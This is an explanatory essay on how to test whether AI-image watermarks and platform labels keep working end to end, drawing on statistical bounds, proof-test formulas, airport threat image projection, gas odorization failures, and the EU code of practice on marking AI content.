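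Collins is right that a calibration test can't by itself prove this similarity. But that doesn't make the choice arbitrary, because physicists had other reasons to think the pulses were a fair substitute, and the rest of the evidence also counted against Weber. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, Franklin considers the case unusual and thinks the substitute signal is adequate in most physics experiments. Even so, *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* finds that calibration and measurement are interrelated at the collider, so calibration isn't always a separate step that comes first.

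Watermarks are an easier case than gravitational waves because anyone can make an AI picture, while nobody in the 1970s could produce a detectable gravitational wave on demand. The regress returns when a tester doesn't know whether a file has a watermark. If a watermark reader finds nothing in a new picture, the generator may have failed to add the watermark or the reader may have missed it, and the result doesn't show which happened. The White House picture caused this kind of problem because nobody outside the White House knew which software had altered it.

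Collins's point about substitutes also applies. A fresh download is a poor substitute for a screenshot that has passed through several apps, so a reader that works on fresh downloads may still miss a signal in the screenshot.

### Readers with a common maker or key

Google's Gemini chatbot and SynthID Detector website both check for Google's watermark. If they agree, the chatbot probably hasn't attached its result to the wrong file, since the website doesn't depend on the chat. But their agreement can't rule out a fault in anything they share. If both use the same decoder and key, both will miss a mark that the decoder can't recognise. If someone finds a way to copy the watermark onto a genuine photograph, both may report it, and the second report will add almost no evidence to the first.

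Content Credentials and a watermark are more like Hacking's two microscopes because they can fail separately. A screenshot removes the credentials but may leave the watermark. However, both will be missing if the generator skips the marking step.

Suppose that half of all pictures are AI-made and that one company makes 60% of these. It marks all its pictures, and its reader finds 80% of the marks. If the reader finds no mark, the chance that a picture is AI-made falls from 50% to 34%. Adding any number of readers that always give the same result as the first leaves it at 34%. A second reader that looks for a separate mark in the same company's pictures, with the same success rate and independent errors, lowers it to 30% if it also finds nothing. If the second reader instead covers other companies, which make another 30% of the AI pictures, and finds 80% of their marks, the chance falls to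 22% when neither reader finds a mark.

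## Tests with known answers

A known-answer test checks whether a silent channel still works by giving it items whose correct result the tester already knows, including some it should report. Physicists did this when they sent artificial pulses into their gravitational-wave detectors. To test an AI watermark, the tester might generate pictures with a tool that should mark them, take ordinary photographs that should have no mark, post both on a social network, and then check from another user's account which ones are labeled.

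### Testing the whole channel

Testing one part at a time is often easier. The company behind the generator can confirm that its reader finds the mark, and the platform can confirm that its software recognises a set of sample files. Both tests can succeed while the channel fails, as it did for Meta AI's images on LinkedIn.

Multiplying the success rates of the separate parts doesn't solve this, because the result is right only if each part receives the same kind of input in real use as in its test.

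A test of the whole channel shows that something failed, but not where. The tester can narrow down the location by saving a copy of the file at each stage and checking every copy with the generator company's reader. If the original has the mark and the copy downloaded from the platform doesn't, the mark was lost on the platform. If both copies have the mark but the page shows no label, the platform either didn't detect the mark or didn't display the result.

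Tests of single parts are still useful when a measurement needs many trials. Showing that a reader's false positive rate is below one in a million would take three million photographs, too many to post by hand.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose a tester sends n marked pictures through the channel and every one gets a label. The miss rate, p, could still be above zero, because a channel that sometimes fails can have a lucky run. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

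(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 300 clean tests, the bound is just under 1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had seen no deaths or complications in a series of operations, and advised using it for more than 30 cases. For ten clean tests, the rule gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

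A single miss in 300 tests raises the bound to about 1.6%, and the tester would then need about 470 tests in total to support a claim that the miss rate is under 1%. Even a good channel, with a true miss rate of 0.5%, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 tests without a miss. A regulator who wanted a miss rate below 1% would therefore do better to require more tests and allow a few misses than to require a perfect score on fewer tests.

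The calculation is also valid only if the tests are independent and the test pictures resemble the ones people post. Three hundred copies of one picture, posted from the same phone, are closer to a single test. If the tester spreads the 300 pictures evenly over ten combinations of generator and platform, each combination gets only 30 tests, and the bound for each is 9.5%.

### How often to test

Three hundred clean results in January don't show that the channel still works in March. If faults arise at a steady rate of λ per year and the tester checks the channel every T years, a fault begins on average halfway between two tests. It therefore lasts about T/2 before anyone finds it, and the share of time for which the channel is dead is:

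share of time dead ≈ λT/2

If the channel fails once a year, it is dead about 4% of the time with monthly tests (1/12 ÷ 2) and about 0.14% of the time with daily tests (1/365 ÷ 2).

Engineers use this formula for equipment such as emergency shut-off valves, which can stand idle for years and then fail when needed. They call the periodic checks proof tests. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), takes the formula from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. It limits the formula to equipment needed no more than once a year, and advises testing much more often than that, so that a test finds the fault before an emergency occurs.

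A labelling channel is in constant use, so pictures start appearing without warnings as soon as it fails. The imaginary platform described earlier shows about 1,590 warnings a day. With monthly testing, a fault would last 15 days on average, and the platform would fail to show about 24,000 warnings. Daily testing would reduce that to about 800.

The formula assumes that faults are rare compared with tests and that repair is immediate. With one fault and one test a year, it gives 50%, but the true figure is about 37%, because a second fault makes no difference to a channel that is already dead. If repair takes R years, the share of dead time becomes roughly λ(T/2 + R). At one fault a year and with a one-week repair, the channel is dead 6.1% of the time with monthly tests and 2.1% with daily tests. A company that already tests daily would gain more from faster repairs than from hourly tests.

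Each test must also catch every fault. If an update makes a reader miss a quarter of the marks it used to find, a tester who sends one picture a day has a 25% chance of noticing the fault each day. Sending ten different pictures a day raises the chance to about 94%.

Some faults never show up in a particular test, however often the tester repeats it. HSE gives the example of a valve with an illustrative fault rate of 0.016 a year, which engineers can test fully only when the plant shuts down every four years. On these figures, the valve has a 3.2% chance of failing when needed. A partial test, which moves the valve slightly without stopping the plant, can find faults that account for 0.009 of the 0.016. Running it every three months cuts the chance of failure to 1.5%. Running it every hour would cut it only to 1.4%, because the remaining faults could still go undetected for up to four years.

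Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, call the assumption that tests reveal every hidden fault "overly optimistic" for many applications. Their arithmetic also applies to watermarks. If a daily upload of a fresh picture can reveal 80% of faults, and only a yearly audit with screenshots and cropped copies can reveal the rest, a channel that develops one fault a year will be fully or partly broken about 10% of the time. That is some 70 times as long as with a perfect daily test.

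### Fictional threats in airport baggage

Airports run known-answer tests on their security officers during ordinary work. A system called threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the officer reports it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that at many airports, under EU rules, officers who find too few of these threats must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening. At the European airport in the study, officers found 88% of the added threats.

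That figure covers only part of the checkpoint. The system adds the threat to an image the machine has already made, so an officer could score well on a machine that produces poor images of real weapons.

The test images can also look wrong. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 officers to rate a sample of 600. After correcting for how they drew the sample, they found that 34% of the images had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the system added the threat to loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it added the threat to a bag. The researchers argue that the system still serves its purpose, since two-thirds of the images seemed realistic. But if officers found all the unrealistic threats, an overall score of 88% would mean that they found only about 82% of the realistic ones.

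Fictional threats are also meant to keep officers alert, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports experiments in which mixing in known targets and telling people afterwards whether they had been right reliably reduced this effect. People seemed to do better because they came to expect targets more often. The results also suggest that test targets help only if they share features with the real ones.

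Other evidence is less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that an earlier team tried seven remedies, and only adding bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare targets. The bursts also increased false positives, as one would expect if people had simply become more willing to report a target. In the breast-screening study, inserting test cases improved detection no more than screening each case twice.

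Watermark readers are software, so they don't become less alert when marks are rare. Test items are useful for revealing faults in them, not for keeping them alert.

### Natural gas and the smell of a leak

Natural gas has no smell, so gas companies add sulphur compounds that let people perceive a leak without an instrument. The US rule, *§ 192.625 Odorization of gas* in the eCFR, requires that a person with a normal sense of smell can readily detect the gas at one-fifth of the lowest concentration that can explode, which is about 1% gas in air.

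Operators must periodically check the strength of the smell with an instrument, though the rule sets no interval. Some small operators, such as landlords who buy gas and pipe it to their tenants, may instead get written confirmation from their supplier and do "sniff" tests at the far ends of their pipes. The sniff tests are close to end-to-end tests because they check the gas after it has passed through the system.

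Almost everyone can read a signal designed this way, but a missing smell can still mislead people, just as a missing label can. In May 2008, workers at an unfinished hotel in San Diego were using gas to push the air out of newly installed pipes. They relied on smell to detect when the gas had arrived, but smelled nothing. The gas exploded and injured 15 workers. Reza and Ibrahim (2013), in *Investigation of Odour Fade, and Subsequent Natural Gas Explosion*, found that about 113 cubic metres of gas had flowed into a fifth-floor room in an hour, and calculated that the mixture became explosive after about 12 minutes.

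The gas had met the federal standard at the hotel's meter. Samples taken after the accident contained 0.16 parts per million of the main odorant at the meter and none on the fifth floor, although the gas in both places was about 95% methane. The new steel pipes had absorbed the odorant. Gas companies usually prevent this in their own new pipes by first saturating them with odorant, but they didn't do this for pipes installed by a customer's contractor. A test at the meter, where the gas company's responsibility ended, could not have exposed the problem because the odorant was lost in the pipes beyond it.

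Soil can also strip the odorant from gas. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Enbridge Inc. Natural Gas–Fueled Home Explosion and Fatality* (2026) describes a house explosion in Utah that killed one person in November 2024. Gas had leaked from a cracked main and travelled about 150 feet underground to the house. The residents knew what gas smelled like but had not noticed the smell, and tests afterwards found acceptable levels of odorant in the distribution system.

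The company had surveyed the area for leaks in April 2022, and the rules required it to do so only every five years. The crack broke through the pipe suddenly, and the residents' accounts suggest that gas was in the house for at least three days before it exploded. Surveys five years apart are far too infrequent to reliably catch a fault that can kill within days. NTSB recommends gas alarms, which detect the gas itself and so still work when the odorant is gone. NTSB's *Natural Gas Alarms Save Lives* adds that some people can't smell the odorant and others may be asleep or in another part of the building.

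### Test items that differ from real ones

A channel may handle test items better than ordinary ones. An engineer's test account might skip the compression applied to ordinary uploads, or staff might take extra care with files they recognise as a test. Laboratories deal with this by using blind samples, which have known contents but look like ordinary work, so the analysts can't give them special attention. A watermark tester can similarly post from ordinary accounts at random times. The accounts need some history, since a platform may treat a new, empty account with suspicion.

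The test files must also be shared the way real ones are, which testers can do by sending them along the routes that pictures commonly take between phones, messaging apps and social networks. Testers will still have to guess at deliberate deception, because people who remove marks don't publish their methods.

A harder problem is that testers look only for faults they can imagine. They can at least turn each fault they find by accident into a permanent test, for instance by always checking a marked and an unmarked file in the same chat. They can also keep files marked with every past version of a watermark and run them through each new reader.

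Testing random combinations helps find faults that nobody has thought of. If a fault makes a platform miss every mark in 2% of the possible combinations of generator, device, edit and file type, a tester who tries 30 random combinations a day has a 45% chance of finding it on the first day and about a 99% chance within a week. This works only for faults within the tester's list, so a new messaging app that removes watermarks will go unnoticed until someone adds it to the list.

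### Who should have access to a reader

Outsiders can test a platform's labels without a tool that reads the marks, but they need one to find where a mark was lost or to test a channel that relies on people checking files themselves. When Indicator and WITNESS looked for dedicated public tools of this kind, several large providers appeared to have none.

A public reader also helps people who want to remove the mark, because they can edit a picture, upload it, and repeat until the reader finds nothing. Someone trying to forge a mark on a genuine photograph can use the reader the same way. Gowal and colleagues note that a watermark is least exposed to attack when a company keeps both the marking software and the reader to itself. Publishing the reader's code and settings is much riskier than offering it through a website, because attackers can then calculate which tiny changes will make it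 fail.

A website can limit how many checks each account makes per day. At 20 checks a day, an attack that needs 10,000 attempts would take one account 500 days, while an honest test with 300 pictures would take 15 days. The limit is less effective against someone who can open hundreds of accounts.

The alternative is to restrict the reader to approved testers such as journalists and researchers. That gives attackers fewer chances to practise, but ordinary people can't check a picture for themselves, and the company may choose who examines its work. Restricting access also helps less when platforms label what they find, because an attacker can post a picture and see whether a label appears.

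For images, a sensible compromise is a public website with a daily limit, plus unlimited access for approved testers. The European Commission's code of practice comes close to this. Signatories must open their reader to the public if the public may see the content, and the code encourages rate limits. Regulators, fact-checkers, news organisations, independent researchers and civil society groups get free, unlimited access.

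Several independent channels can reduce dependence on any one reader. Besides adding a watermark and signed metadata, a company can keep a fingerprint of each picture it generates, a compact numerical description it can later compare with a suspicious file. Gowal and colleagues describe fingerprints as complementary to watermarks because fingerprints are more prone to false positives than to false negatives.

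The benefit depends on how the company combines the results. If a watermark reader and a fingerprint search each find 90% of AI pictures and their errors are independent, 99% will trigger at least one, but only 81% will trigger both. Reporting a picture when either responds catches more fakes but includes the false positives of both. Requiring both makes forgery harder, because a genuine photograph with a copied watermark won't match the company's records.

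Independent channels can also test each other continuously. If a company watermarks every picture it signs, each file that arrives with valid Content Credentials should also contain a watermark, so a platform can use these files to test its watermark reader without preparing any test pictures. If it receives 1,000 such files a day and suddenly finds the watermark in only 700, something is wrong. However, the check covers only files that still have their credentials, which have probably been altered less than most, and it can't reveal a fault that removes both marks.

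### What the EU code requires

Signatories to the code must test their marking and detection before they release a system and "regularly thereafter", in conditions that represent real use. The tests must include marked and unmarked content, and pictures of different sizes and kinds. They must also cover deliberate attacks and everyday changes such as cropping, screenshots and printing followed by scanning. These are good requirements, and they cover the mark and the detector as one system.

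But the code sets no maximum error rate and doesn't define "regularly". A company that tested once a year and had one fault a year could have a channel that was broken more than a third of the time. Companies can choose whether to bring in independent experts.

A company that builds its product on another firm's model may rely on that firm's tests, although the company remains legally responsible. This could repeat the problem at the San Diego hotel, where the supplier's gas was fine at the meter. The model may mark every picture correctly, but the product may then destroy the marks by shrinking or converting the pictures. The company could guard against this by testing files that its own customers have downloaded.

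The code also doesn't require providers to check whether a platform labels their pictures. Providers must show clear results in their own readers, but the code only encourages signatories that run platforms to preserve metadata. For now, verifying the labels that people see on a social network depends largely on the platforms' own tests and on outside audits.

Two less prominent requirements should make faults easier to investigate. A reader must show, where technically feasible, whether its result comes from metadata, a watermark or another method. Users must also be able to download a digitally signed result that identifies the file, the reader and the time of the check. With a signed result, The Intercept's journalists could have proved to Google which file they had checked and what result they got.
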